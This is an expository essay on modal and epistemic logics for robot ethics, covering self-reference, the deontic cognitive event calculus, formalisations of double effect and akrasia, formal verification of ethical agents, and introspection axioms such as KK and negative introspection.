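# Self-reference and higher-order modal reasoning in logics for robots: what they can and cannot represent

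## Modal logic for robots and three kinds of self-reference

In logic-based artificial intelligence, a program stores facts as sentences of a formal language and reaches conclusions by proof. Some researchers in robot ethics write rules of conduct in such a language so that a robot can derive what it may and may not do. Many ethical rules concern the beliefs, intentions and acts of whoever has to follow them, so a robot that reasons by those rules needs a language that can refer to the robot itself, to what it knows and to what it is doing. Logicians have built several such languages. They differ in what they can express, and the most expressive ones run into paradox.

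### Knowledge bases

*Logical Theories for Agent Introspection* (Bolander, 2003), a doctoral thesis at the Technical University of Denmark, explains the basic idea with a truck. A sign says that vehicles higher than 2 metres cannot pass through the tunnel, and the truck is 3 metres high. As formulas, these are "for every x, if height(x) > 2 then x cannot pass" and "height(truck) = 3". Since 3 > 2, a short proof shows that the truck cannot pass, which is a reason to look for another route. Each line of the proof follows from earlier ones by a rule about the form of sentences, so a program can carry it out.

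An agent's knowledge base is the set of sentences it reasons from. Suppose a robot among toy blocks has a knowledge base of three sentences: the black block is on the floor, the dotted block is on the black one, and the white block is on the floor. To build a tower, the robot works out the result of each possible move and picks the moves that end in a tower. It can also answer questions that the base doesn't answer directly. For example, if the base also contains the general rule that no two blocks can each be on top of the other, the robot can prove that the black block is not on the dotted one. Bolander calls the sentences in the base explicit knowledge and what follows from them implicit knowledge.

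"The robot knows" therefore means only that a sentence is in the base or follows from it. Engineers sometimes also say that a thermostat knows the room is cold, although it stores no sentences. That usage is harmless as a description from outside, but it doesn't help a robot that has to reason about its own knowledge, because the robot itself needs access to the sentences.

### Knows, believes, ought

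The sentence On(white, floor) does not specify whether the robot knows that the white block is on the floor, merely believes it, or intends to put it there. A modal operator is a symbol that applies to a whole sentence and specifies an agent's attitude toward it. K On(white, floor) means that the robot knows the white block is on the floor, and B On(white, floor) means that the robot believes it is. If someone picks up the block while the robot's camera is off, the robot still believes the block is on the floor, so the B sentence remains true, but the K sentence becomes false because an agent can only know what is true.

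*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) uses a logic for robot ethics called the deontic cognitive event calculus. ("Deontic" means "having to do with duty".) Its operators include K for "knows", B for "believes" and O for "ought". They carry an agent and a time, so K(a, t, p) means that agent a knows at time t that p. In one simulation, a runaway trolley is heading for two people, and the agent has an obligation, in the trolley situation, to see to it now that neither of them dies. O takes both a situation and a thing to be done in it, because the simpler "ought" of standard deontic logic, which takes no situation, leads to well-known contradictions. The calculus then derives an intention from three premises: the agent knows that it is in the trolley situation, it has the obligation, and it believes that it has the obligation, which is written by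 putting an O sentence inside a B sentence.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord use a murder case to explain why "knows" needs a special kind of symbol, an operator. An agent knows that the owner of the knife is the killer but does not know that Moe is the killer, though Moe owns the knife. In ordinary first-order logic, the logic of "all" and "some" applied to individuals, we can replace one name for a thing with another. If "knows" were an ordinary predicate, this replacement would imply that the agent knows Moe is the killer, which contradicts the starting assumption. An operator prevents this replacement in the sentence inside it.

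The example is sound, but one can still keep "knows" as a predicate by applying it to the name of a sentence, as if the sentence stood in quotation marks. Bolander's thesis adopts this predicate treatment. Moe's case does not count against it, because swapping names inside quotation marks is not legitimate either. The predicate treatment runs into trouble with sentences that refer to themselves.

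### Two ways to give the operators a meaning

Most logicians explain K using possible worlds, an approach Jaakko Hintikka worked out in 1962. Under this approach, an agent knows p in a world w if and only if p is true in every world the agent cannot distinguish from w (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Epistemic Logic*, 2019).

An example with two worlds shows how this works. Bolander imagines that the dotted block, sitting on the black one, hides part of the floor from the robot. In world 1, the white block is on the hidden part of the floor, and in world 2, nothing is there. The camera picture is the same in both, so whichever world it is in, the robot cannot rule out either one. Let world 1 be the actual world.

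- "The dotted block is on the black block" is true in both worlds, so the robot knows it.
- "The white block is on the floor" is true in world 1 and false in world 2. The robot does not know it, and does not know its negation either.
- "The robot does not know that the white block is on the floor" is true in world 1, as we have just found. The same calculation makes it true in world 2. It is true in both worlds, so the robot knows it.

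The last result is a piece of self-knowledge, K¬K On(white, floor), where ¬ means "not". Nobody had to enter it into the model. It comes from the pattern of worlds that the robot cannot tell apart, and other patterns give agents with less insight into themselves. (General principles of this kind, such as "if I know p, I know that I know p", go by the name of introspection axioms.)

In this approach, an agent that knows a sentence automatically knows every logically equivalent sentence, however long the proof that connects them, because equivalent sentences are true in exactly the same worlds. This idealisation is called logical omniscience. Bolander finds it unreasonable for both people and machines, though tolerable if K stands for implicit knowledge.

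The alternative is to explain a symbol by the rules for reasoning with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof-Theoretic Semantics* traces the idea to the logician Gerhard Gentzen, who regarded the rules for introducing a symbol as something like its definition. For example, you may assert "if A then B" once you have derived B from the assumption A, and you may conclude B from "if A then B" together with A. On this view, a person who has mastered those two rules understands "if A then B", and explaining its meaning doesn't require truth or worlds.

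Govindarajulu and Bringsjord reject possible worlds and apply this idea to modal operators. Their rules lead from perceiving p to knowing p, from knowing p to believing p, and from knowing p to p itself. The robot with the blocked view perceives that the dotted block is on the black one, so the rules yield that it knows this. They do not yield that the robot knows the white block is on the floor, because no premise leads to that conclusion. But failing to prove that the robot knows something is not the same as proving that it does not know it. In the two-world model, the robot's ignorance and its knowledge of that ignorance both followed without further assumptions. With rules of inference, each needs a premise or a rule that leads to it.

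In exchange, a logic of this sort is easy to extend. According to Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, any new operator is acceptable as long as it comes with appropriate rules. Philosophers' standard example of what inappropriate rules can do is the made-up connective "tonk", which takes its introduction rule from "or" and its elimination rule from "and". From A you may infer "A tonk B", and from "A tonk B" you may infer B, so any sentence proves any other. Giving up possible worlds also doesn't get rid of omniscience, because one rule of the calculus gives an agent knowledge of everything that is provable from what it knows. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord describe the resulting agents as idealised.

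### Events that start and end facts

A robot also has to keep track of change. The event calculus, which Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced in 1986, is a first-order theory for working out what is true at a given time from what happens when and what each event does. Shanahan, in *The Event Calculus Explained*, builds a simple version from a handful of predicates. A fact that can change over time is a fluent. Events initiate fluents and terminate them, and a fluent is "clipped" between two times if some event in between terminates it. The central axiom runs:

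A fluent holds at time t2 if an event initiated it at some earlier time t1 and no event terminated it between t1 and t2.

In the textbook Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents, a pickup action initiates the fact that a robot is carrying an object. Suppose a robot picks up a parcel at time 3 and puts it down at time 8, which terminates that fact. The robot is carrying the parcel at time 5, because the pickup initiated the fact at 3 and nothing terminated it between 3 and 5. At time 10 the axiom no longer applies, because the put-down has clipped, or terminated, the fact. In the simple version, nothing more follows, but Shanahan's full version has mirror-image axioms from which it follows that the robot is not carrying the parcel.

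All this depends on an assumption that people make without noticing, that nothing happens beyond what has been listed. If the robot beeps at time 4, nothing so far rules out that beeping makes it drop parcels. Stating every such non-effect would be hopeless, and the frame problem is how to avoid having to do so. Shanahan's solution is to assume by default that only the listed events occur and that they have only the listed effects.

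The event calculus has no operators for knowledge (K), belief (B) or obligation (O). The deontic cognitive event calculus extends it with modal operators that apply to event calculus sentences, so one can write "the robot knows at time 5 that it is carrying the parcel at time 5".

### Two things called "higher-order"

Writers on these logics use "higher-order" in two senses, and a logic can be strong in one and weak in the other.

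In epistemic logic, a higher-order attitude (less ambiguously, a nested attitude) is an attitude about an attitude, such as knowing that one knows or believing that Alice believes something. In MIRI's 2014 interview *Thomas Bolander on self-reference and agent introspection*, Bolander calls knowledge of plain facts first-order, knowledge about such knowledge second-order, and so on. He reports that children master the second level at around age four and the third at seven or eight, and that adults seldom go beyond the third or fourth. Even the simplest modal logic allows nesting to any depth, because the knowledge operator K applies to any sentence, including one that begins with K.

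Higher-order *logic*, by contrast, lets "all" and "some" range over properties and propositions as well as individual things. Expressing "I believe that some of my beliefs are false" requires higher-order logic or some substitute, because "some" here ranges over things believed.

Bolander illustrates the difference with two formulas for the ignorance of a robot that has just heard of a new striped block. In the first, the robot knows that, for every block x, it does not know whether x is on the striped block or the striped block is on x. A first-order modal logic can express this, because it requires only nesting and ordinary quantification over blocks. In the second, the robot knows that there is no sentence x such that x is about the striped block and the robot knows x. This formula is shorter and covers far more, including the block's weight and owner as well as its position. But it requires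 quantification over what the robot knows, which Bolander gets by making "knows" a predicate of named sentences. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's calculus allows nested operators, but the version they used in 2017 does not support quantification over formulas.

### Three kinds of self-reference

The term "self-reference" is even looser. Bolander's thesis opens with a list of introspective beliefs that an agent might hold. In one, the agent says it knows nothing about a certain striped block. In another, it has a belief about which cards Alice thinks it holds. The last reads "I do not believe this very sentence". Every item is in the first person, most concern somebody's knowledge or beliefs, and the last refers to itself. Three simpler sentences show that these are separate abilities, although they look like one in the list.

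In the sentence *Robot 7 knows that robot 7 does not know where the striped block is*, an agent has an attitude to its own attitudes. Any logic with a K operator and a name for the robot can express this. The sentence does not contain "I" or refer to itself.

The sentence *My gripper is closed* uses the first-person "I". It ascribes no knowledge or belief to anyone, so a language could express it without the operators K and B. "I" also differs from an ordinary name. A robot may know that robot 7's battery is nearly flat and still not head for the charger, because it does not know that it is robot 7. In the trolley simulation, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord simply write "I" for the acting agent. That constant is a first-person term only if some rule treats it differently from a serial number.

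The sentence "This sentence has exactly six words" refers to itself but not to any agent. Formal arithmetic contains sentences of this kind, because we can number its sentences and then use statements about the numbers to refer to them. It needs neither a knowledge operator K nor a word for "I" to do this. Once a language has a word for knowledge, the same construction yields "Mr X does not know this sentence", and reasonable-looking assumptions about knowledge can then lead to a contradiction.

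Bolander tests for this last kind by drawing an arrow from each sentence to the sentences it refers to or has as parts. A sentence is self-referential if the arrows lead back to it. From "the robot knows that it does not know that the black block is on the dotted block", the arrows lead to "it does not know that the black block is on the dotted block", then to "it knows that the black block is on the dotted block", and finally to "the black block is on the dotted block", where they stop. Nested attitudes by themselves never produce a loop, because each arrow leads to a shorter sentence. Quantification over sentences can produce one, because a sentence may be among those it quantifies over.

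This is why the thesis treats self-reference as an automatic result of strong introspection in a language that can quantify over its own sentences. By the time of his MIRI interview, Bolander had come to prefer modal operators, which cannot express self-referential sentences, because they avoid the paradoxes and reasoning with them often requires less computation. He leaves open whether agents with strong powers of introspection would eventually need such sentences. A claim that one logic handles self-reference better than its rivals therefore combines three separate claims, about nested attitudes, the first person, and sentences that refer to themselves. The deontic cognitive event calculus could do better on either of the first two and have no advantage on the third.

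## Why ethical rules refer to the agent's own mind and acts

A robot can obey many rules without any means of referring to itself. To keep to a speed limit in a hospital corridor, it needs a speedometer and a number to compare the reading with. Bringsjord, Licato and colleagues, in *Real Robots that Pass Human Tests of Self-Consciousness*, think that moral competence takes more. People are morally competent partly because they know what they themselves ought to do, they argue, whereas a mouse cannot say to itself that it ought to share its cheese. Applied to robots, the argument has three premises:

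1. Under some ethical rules, whether an act is permissible depends on what the agent believes and intends.
2. A robot that applies such a rule to itself must represent its own beliefs and intentions.
3. It must represent them in the first person, as "I intend this" and not merely as "robot 7 intends this".

Engineers who work on formal verification instead write down the rule, prove that the robot's program satisfies it, and then switch the robot on. On this view, the robot only has to behave well and needs no sentences about itself.

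### Rules about intentions

The usual example of a rule about intentions is the doctrine of double effect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, it sometimes permits an agent to cause a harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end, even though it would forbid the same harm as a means to that end. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord ran their version on two trolley cases. In one, the agent diverts the trolley onto a side track, where it kills one person instead of two. In the other, the agent stops the trolley by pushing a person in front of it. Their software accepts the first act and rejects the second, although one person dies in each.

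The two cases differ only in whether the death is a means to the rescue, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord define "means" without mentioning anyone's mind, so comparing the cases shows less about intentions than it seems to. Roughly, they delete from the axioms every formula about the things involved in the harm. If the good effect then does not occur, the harm was a means to it.

Their example of two self-driving cars is better evidence. Both cars have the same options and the same utility function (a table of how good or bad each outcome is), and each must hit either a human or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can. Under the doctrine, only that car acts impermissibly.

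A strict consequentialist would reply that both cars did the right thing, and for this one collision that seems reasonable. But the intention still matters for the next drive, when there is a dog on the road and no human. An observer can't always infer the intention from the utility function. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord point out that winning a million dollars has high utility for most people, but few of them intend to win it, because they know it is out of reach.

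Olson (2026) makes a related complaint in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* about machine ethics, the field that tries to build moral reasoning into machines. Many systems in the field encode morality as axioms about actions, such as "do not harm", and so ignore the agent's purpose. Olson's logic evaluates an action together with its purpose. This supports the premise that some rules concern the agent's mind, but it does not settle who has to do the evaluating.

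### When the harm falls on oneself

The doctrine of double effect handles self-sacrifice badly. Someone who jumps in front of a trolley to stop it uses her own death as a means, so the doctrine forbids the jump for the same reason that it forbids the push. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019), in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, set out an extended version that makes room for such cases. An act is permissible if and only if it meets all of these conditions:

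1. When it acts, the agent believes that the act is not forbidden.
2. When it acts, the agent believes that the good effects outweigh the bad by more than some fixed amount.
3. When it acts, the agent intends only the good effects (3a) and none of the bad ones (3b).
4. The agent does not use the bad effects as a means to the good ones, unless it knows that the bad effects fall only on itself.
5. If there are bad effects, the agent would rather the situation were different and it did not have to act.

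In the version from 2017, the first two conditions were plain facts: the act is not forbidden, and its net utility is high enough. The extended version turns both into beliefs, so every condition now mentions the agent's state of mind. (The last one concerns what the agent would prefer if things were otherwise, and the 2017 formalisation leaves it out as too hard to compute.)

The exception in condition 4 requires the robot to know, in the first person, that the harm falls only on itself. Suppose that a robot beside the track can save two people by rolling in front of the trolley, and that a control centre sends it a forecast: "The only casualty will be robot 7." The robot accepts the forecast and knows that the harm falls only on robot 7. It is robot 7 but, like the robot with the nearly flat battery, it doesn't know this, because a fault has wiped its record of its own serial number. It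 therefore doesn't know that the harm falls only on itself, so the exception doesn't apply and the rule forbids the rescue.

All of this depends on the word "knows". If the exception read "unless the bad effects fall only on the agent", an engineer could check it by looking at who gets hurt, without asking what the robot thinks. One reason to prefer the version with "knows" is that an agent that sets out to use whoever happens to be on the track, and turns out to be the only one there, has not sacrificed itself in the ordinary sense. But this reason concerns how to judge the agent, and a designer who cares only about who gets hurt could leave "knows" out.

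From the extended doctrine, Govindarajulu and colleagues draw four requirements on any logic for modelling ethical principles:

- It needs several modal operators, because the rules mention beliefs, intentions and obligations side by side.
- The operators must carry times, since what counts is what the agent believed and intended when it acted.
- It must express *de se* attitudes, meaning attitudes about oneself as oneself, as in "the agent believes that she herself is in danger".
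- It needs quantifiers ("all" and "some") to compare actions and rank them by their consequences.

Only the *de se* requirement concerns the first person, and Govindarajulu and colleagues derive it from condition 4. They also present a small fragment of the deontic cognitive event calculus, which they say meets the other three requirements but not this one. The fragment refers to agents by names from a fixed list, so a formula can express the belief that robot 7 will be the only casualty, but not the robot's belief that "I will be the only casualty." A fuller version of the calculus, DCEC*, has a special term for expressing first-person beliefs.

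### Acting against one's own judgement

In philosophy, akrasia means acting against one's own judgement, as when someone knows he ought to stop drinking but orders another glass. *Akratic robots and the computational logic thereof* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and colleagues, 2014) defines it formally for robots, and *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us* (Bringsjord and Giancola, 2019) reproduces the definition. In their example, a robot has orders to hold any enemy robot it captures, but it also wants to destroy such robots. It is obliged to keep holding its prisoner and forbidden to destroy it.

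The table gives the eight conditions in slightly simplified symbols. Here r is the robot and r\* is the robot as it thinks of itself. The letter f stands for "r\* does the forbidden act" and o for "r\* does the obligatory act". Φ describes the circumstances that create the obligation, D means "desires" and I means "intends". A condition is self-directed if it includes the robot's attitude towards its own act or duty, and nested if one operator is inside another.

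| Condition | In symbols | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent believes that it ought to do the obligatory act. | B(r, now, O(r\*, t, Φ, o)) | nested, self-directed |
| 2. It desires to do the forbidden act. | D(r, now, f) | self-directed |
| 3. Doing the forbidden act entails not doing the obligatory one. | f → ¬o | neither |
| 4. The agent knows that this is so. | K(r, now, f → ¬o) | self-directed |
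| 5. When it acts, its desire overrides its belief about what it ought to do. | I(r, t, f) ∧ ¬I(r, t, o) | self-directed |
| 6. It does the forbidden act. | f | neither |
| 7. It does so because of its desire. | f is provable with the desire among the premises, and not provable without it | a fact about proofs |
| 8. Later, it believes that it ought to have done the obligatory act instead. | B(r, later, O(r\*, t, Φ, o)) | nested, self-directed |

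Five of the eight conditions are self-directed. Two are nested, but only in that each involves a belief about an obligation. No condition requires the robot to have a belief about its own beliefs. One of the nested conditions, later regret, may be optional, since Thero (2024), a co-author of the 2014 paper, mentions it only as a possible addition to a definition of akrasia.

Bringsjord and colleagues admit that their treatment of "overriding" is purely mechanical, in that the robot intends one act and does not intend the other. It leaves out the surge of emotion that people usually feel when they give in. Condition 7 has a different limitation. An engineer can test it by removing the desire from the robot's knowledge base and checking whether the act still follows. The result is a statement about what the knowledge base can prove, and they state it outside the language of the calculus, so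 the robot has no single formula that expresses "I did it because I wanted to".

Akrasia is also an awkward example for the argument, because a robot with no beliefs about its own duties can never meet condition 1 and so cannot be akratic under this definition. It might still destroy the prisoner, which would be just as bad for the prisoner. Only robots that represent themselves can have this fault, so the definition alone gives no reason to build one. Such a reason would have to come from prevention, since a robot that can represent its duty, its desire and the conflict between them has what it needs to notice the problem before it acts.

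### What designers can check from outside

Work on checking robots by proof began partly with the same research group. In *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) proposed that robots should perform only actions that are provably permissible in a deontic logic we choose. In *Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics*, Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2015) applied Hyper, an automatic theorem prover, to the hospital example from that paper.

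A hospital has two robots, one that can end a patient's life support and another that can delay a patient's pain medication. The robots have four candidate codes of conduct. Under code J, the first robot ought to end life support, and J\* adds that the second ought to delay the medication. Under code O, the second robot ought not to delay the medication, and O\* adds that the first ought not to end life support. Further formulas rank the outcomes, and the best is the one in which neither robot does these things.

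Furbach and colleagues use standard deontic logic, in which something is obligatory if it is true in every ideal world, meaning every world where all the norms hold. To show that O\* guarantees the best outcome, they assume that O\* is in force and that some ideal world lacks the best outcome. Hyper finds a contradiction in about 2.6 seconds. Under O\*, neither robot does its harmful act in any ideal world, and the best outcome follows whenever neither does, so every ideal world has the best outcome. O\* is the only one of the four codes that passes this test.

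None of these formulas refers to a belief or an intention, or nests one operator inside another. But the result concerns only ideal worlds. It shows that the best outcome follows if the robots do what O\* requires, and whether they will do it depends on their programs.

*Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) therefore checks the program that makes the choice. Its agent selects an emergency landing site for a pilotless aircraft. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), a planner gives the agent candidate plans, each labelled with the ethical principles it would affect. A policy ranks the principles from most to least serious: do not harm people, do not harm animals, do not damage yourself, do not damage property.

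*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes the test, in which the possible landing sites were a field with power lines, a field with people in it, an empty public road and an empty field. A model checker, a program that explores every possible run of a system, checked every combination of available sites and confirmed, for example, that the aircraft lands on the road only when no empty field is available. The checker runs on the agent's actual code, an approach that *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) calls the model checking of programs.

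"Do not damage yourself" is a rule about the agent, but the aircraft follows it without a first-person term. The planner labels any plan that would damage the aircraft, and the agent compares labels. Dennis and Fisher report a similar result for a robot that follows Asimov's three laws, the third of which requires a robot to protect its own existence. They proved that the robot selects a task that breaks the third law only when every alternative breaks the first or second.

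Outside checks can also cover beliefs, because the same model checker accepts formulas with an operator for "the agent believes". *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) gives the example of checking that a robot will eventually believe it has reached its goal. The check is done before the robot runs, so it does not slow the robot down.

For intentions, there is a smart home that reasons by double effect. Dennis and Fisher describe its model as a list of actions, consequences, causal rules and utilities, plus a table in which the designers declare the intended consequences of each action. The house does not have to work out what it intends. At night, with a fire in the building, it should turn on the lights and evacuate everyone. Having the lights on has a utility of −1, because it uses electricity, and people being safe has a utility of +10. The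 house refuses to evacuate them. People need light to find their way out, so the slightly bad effect is a causal means to the good one, and the doctrine forbids that. (In the simplified model that Dennis and Fisher print, the lights are also an intended effect with negative utility, which breaks a second condition.)

The house's designers had misjudged what their rule implied. The house had no false beliefs about itself, so more self-knowledge would not have helped. Dennis and Fisher conclude that a system needs verification even when the people it serves have approved its values. They now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a further consequence of the lights being on, which would remove the harm from the causal chain.

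### Which rules still require a first person

Someone who judges a robot by a rule about intentions needs access to its intentions, but the robot itself needn't have any sentences about them. The premise that a robot must represent its own beliefs and intentions confuses that access with self-representation. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord accept much of this, since they offer their software for checking existing systems as well as building new ones. They ask that a system expose what it intends and what it may not do. A simple planner already exposes what it intends, because its designers give it an explicit goal, even though it has no formula for "I have this goal". A system that exposes nothing is impossible to verify, they write, and asking it to report its intentions means trusting that the report is true.

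In their own formalisation of double effect, the statement that an act complies with the doctrine cannot be expressed in the language of their calculus, because its definition refers to what the axioms can prove. An engineer can therefore establish that an act complies, but, as they concede, "agents themselves might not know that".

Checks before deployment also have limits, because a robot that goes on learning may come to follow rules that nobody has examined. *Ensuring trustworthy and ethical behaviour in intelligent logical agents* (2024) proposes a second layer of rules inside the agent, which monitors what the first layer is about to do and blocks unethical actions. Dennis and Fisher suggest that a system which adapts to its users could re-verify itself against standard scenarios. Such a robot contains sentences about its own conduct, but a third-person description is enough because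 the monitoring layer can refer to the rest of the program by name.

Recent work on verification mostly extends the outside approach. *Formal Raising* (2026) applies ethical checks throughout a system's development instead of only to the finished product. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation of Risk-Based Ethical* (2025) uses Petri nets, a mathematical notation for processes, to test models of ethical decision-making.

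Outside checking therefore covers rules about acts and outcomes, and rules about beliefs and intentions when the system makes these readable. It also covers some rules about the robot's own safety, as in the aircraft example. The label for damage to the aircraft works because the planner plans only for that aircraft, so it never has to work out which machine is "me". A robot does have to work this out when it receives information that identifies a machine by name, as in the forecast about robot 7. Designers can avoid the problem by ensuring that the robot always knows its own serial number, which then serves in place of "I".

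The exception for self-sacrifice is harder to check from outside if we keep the word "knows". An engineer can test whether the robot knows that the harm falls only on itself, but the robot can pass only if it is capable of that knowledge. The same holds for the akratic robot's belief that it ought to hold its prisoner. In both cases, even an external checker has to test for a first-person attitude in the robot.

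## Knowing that one knows, and knowing that one does not

A robot that has to fetch a striped block must notice that it doesn't know where the block is, because otherwise it has no reason to go and look. Bolander says one use of introspection is to let an agent work out what it still has to learn before it can carry out a task. In the earlier example with the half-hidden floor, the robot knew of its ignorance without any extra assumption. Logicians disagree about whether that should always be so, and about whether an agent that knows something always knows that it knows it.

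### Four axioms

Let p be "the door is shut". In the last column of the table, a world v is possible from a world w if what the agent knows in w (or believes, for D) does not rule out v.

| Axiom | In symbols | Claim about a robot | Condition on the worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | Kp → p | If the robot knows that the door is shut, the door is shut. | Every world is possible from itself. |
| D | Bp → ¬B¬p | The robot does not believe both that the door is shut and that it is not. | From every world, at least one world is possible. |
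| 4 | Kp → KKp | If the robot knows that the door is shut, it knows that it knows this. | If v is possible from w and u is possible from v, then u is possible from w. |
| 5 | ¬Kp → K¬Kp | If the robot does not know that the door is shut, it knows that it does not. | If u and v are both possible from w, then v is possible from u. |

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, each axiom holds for every sentence p exactly when the worlds meet its condition. T separates knowledge from belief, since a robot can believe that an open door is shut. Belief usually gets the weaker axiom D instead, along with versions of 4 and 5 that have B in place of K. T and 5 together imply 4 and produce the logic called S5. S5 fits the view that knowledge is the ability to tell worlds apart, because a robot that cannot tell one world from a second cannot tell the second from the first. Many computer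 scientists use S5 for knowledge and combine D, 4 and 5 for belief.

A robot can satisfy axioms 4 and 5 fairly easily for belief. To find out whether it believes that the door is shut, it can search its knowledge base for that sentence. If the sentence is only implicit, though, the robot has to search for a proof, which may take a long time. And if belief is a predicate of named sentences instead of an operator, perfect introspection becomes inconsistent. But whether the robot knows, rather than merely believes, that the door is shut depends partly on whether the door is actually shut, which it cannot settle by searching its knowledge base.

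### A stuck sensor

Suppose that the door sensor jams in the position "shut" and somebody then opens the door. The robot believes that the door is shut. It has no reason to doubt the sensor, so it also believes that it knows this. This is an ordinary malfunction, and a logic for robots ought to be able to describe it. Yet four plausible premises rule it out:

- **Axiom 5:** if the robot does not know something, it knows that it does not.
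- **Knowledge implies belief:** Kp → Bp, for every sentence p.
- **Consistency:** the robot's beliefs obey axiom D.
- **Conviction:** Bp → BKp. If the robot believes something, it believes that it knows it.

The contradiction takes five steps.

1. The door is open, so by axiom T the robot does not know that it is shut: ¬Kp.
2. By axiom 5, the robot knows that it does not know this: K¬Kp.
3. Knowledge implies belief, so the robot believes that it does not know this: B¬Kp.
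4. The robot believes that the door is shut, so by conviction it believes that it knows this: BKp.
5. The robot now has two contradictory beliefs, which consistency forbids.

*Should Knowledge Entail Belief?* presents a similar argument by the philosopher Wolfgang Lenzen, which also starts from a false belief that the agent is certain of. But the open door matters only in step 1. The other steps work for any sentence that the robot believes but does not know, so under the four premises every belief is knowledge. Since knowledge also implies belief, the two are the same. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Kraus and Lehmann stated this collapse in 1986, and van der Hoek showed in 1993 that giving up any one of the four premises prevents it.

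### Which premise to drop

Dropping conviction, which seems the easiest premise to give up, lets the logic represent a robot that thinks it likely that a door is shut without taking itself to know it. This does not help with the robot with the stuck sensor, which does take itself to know. The other three premises still prove BKp → Kp, so an agent that believes it knows something does know it. Wiśniewski (2025), in *Doxastic Arrogance Paradox*, points out that the consequences are strange. With axiom T added, merely believing that one knows Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) would guarantee that the conjecture is true.

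Giving up consistency is worse. In possible-worlds semantics, an agent believes whatever is true in all the worlds that fit its beliefs. No world fits contradictory beliefs, so a robot that holds them believes everything and can't choose a route.

Joseph Halpern avoids the problem by letting knowledge imply belief only for sentences that contain no K or B. This blocks step 3 but leaves step 2, so the robot with the stuck sensor still *knows* that it does not know the door is shut, even though nothing in the example could have given it that knowledge.

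Axiom 5 is the source of the problem. A robot with no information about the door can discover its ignorance by searching its knowledge base. But the robot with the stuck sensor has a sentence about the door in its knowledge base, so it would have to find out that the sentence is false to discover its ignorance.

A model with two worlds shows that dropping axiom 5 is enough to let a robot believe wrongly that it knows something. In the good world the sensor works and the door is shut, and in the bad world the sensor is stuck and the door is open. In both worlds, the robot believes it is in the good one. It knows this when it is in the good world, but when it is in the bad world it can't rule out either. So in the bad world the robot believes that the door is shut, and believes that it knows this, but does not know it. Consistency, conviction and the rule that knowledge implies belief all hold.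 Axiom 5 fails because in the bad world the robot can't rule out the good one, where it does know that the door is shut.

One can object that the sensor gives the same reading in both worlds, so a robot with a working sensor shouldn't be able to rule out that the sensor is stuck. If so, the robot never knows that the door is shut, even when it is, and it should stop believing that it knows. This objection keeps axiom 5 and gives up conviction. Hintikka rejected axiom 5 instead, denying that possibility has to work in both directions. My present information allows for a state in which I know more, but once I am in that state, my present ignorance is no longer possible.

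Deleting axiom 5 does not help if the two-way assumption returns in another form. Wiśniewski replaces axiom 5 with the principle ¬p → K¬Kp. Under this principle, if the door is open, the robot knows that it does not know the door is shut. The principle holds whenever the possibility relation is symmetric. Together with consistency and the rule that knowledge implies belief, it again implies that whatever an agent believes it knows is true, and adding conviction brings back the full collapse.

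A logic for a robot that treats its sensors as a source of knowledge must therefore drop the two-way assumption, and axiom 5 with it. S5 still works when nothing deceives the robot, as with the half-hidden floor. Similarly, under the rules of the deontic cognitive event calculus, whatever a robot perceives is true, so an engineer can't enter the stuck sensor's reading as a perception.

### The dispute over axiom 4

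Axiom 4 holds in the model with the stuck sensor, so that example doesn't count against it. Hintikka defended the axiom, but only for a demanding concept of knowledge that requires conclusive evidence. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle* reconstructs the argument, evidence is conclusive if, once you have it, no further inquiry could give you a reason to stop believing. If your evidence for p left open that you don't know p, further inquiry could reveal that you don't know it, which would be a reason to stop believing it. Conclusive evidence for p therefore rules out that you don't know p, so it lets you know that you know p.

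Hintikka himself saw problems with this concept. Its standards seem unrealistically high, and conclusive evidence makes further inquiry pointless, even though philosophers and scientists ought to encourage inquiry. A robot's sensors never supply such evidence, because a technician can always report that one of them was stuck. On this concept, the robot knows very little about its surroundings, so axiom 4 rarely applies.

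Timothy Williamson's argument against axiom 4 starts with someone who feels freezing at dawn and hot by noon. She pays close attention to how she feels, but she warms up so slowly that she notices no change from one millisecond to the next. Williamson argues that if she knows at one moment that she feels cold, then she still feels cold a millisecond later, since otherwise her belief could too easily have been false to count as knowledge. Now suppose that whenever she feels cold, she knows it. She feels cold at dawn, so she knows it, so she still feels cold a millisecond later, and so on until noon, which contradicts the fact that she feels hot at noon. At some moment, then, she feels cold without being in a position to know it. Williamson applies the same reasoning to any condition that one can gain or lose gradually, including knowing something.

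A robot whose rangefinder can't distinguish distances one centimetre apart shows how such a margin for error breaks axiom 4. Suppose the wall is 10 cm away, so the robot can't rule out 9 or 11. It knows that the wall is less than 12 cm away, because that is true at 9, 10 and 11. But if the wall were 11 cm away, the robot couldn't rule out 12 and wouldn't know this. Since it can't rule out 11, it doesn't know that it knows the wall is less than 12 cm away.

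A designer can reasonably reply that a digital rangefinder stores an exact number, which the robot can read. If the number is 10 and the robot knows that the error is at most one centimetre, it knows the wall is between 9 and 11 cm away. It also knows that it knows this, because the stored number is the same in all the worlds it can't rule out. Axiom 4 fails only if the robot's access to its own readings is inexact too. Williamson's example involves that kind of inexact access, since it concerns how well people can tell what they feel, but software can read a stored number exactly.

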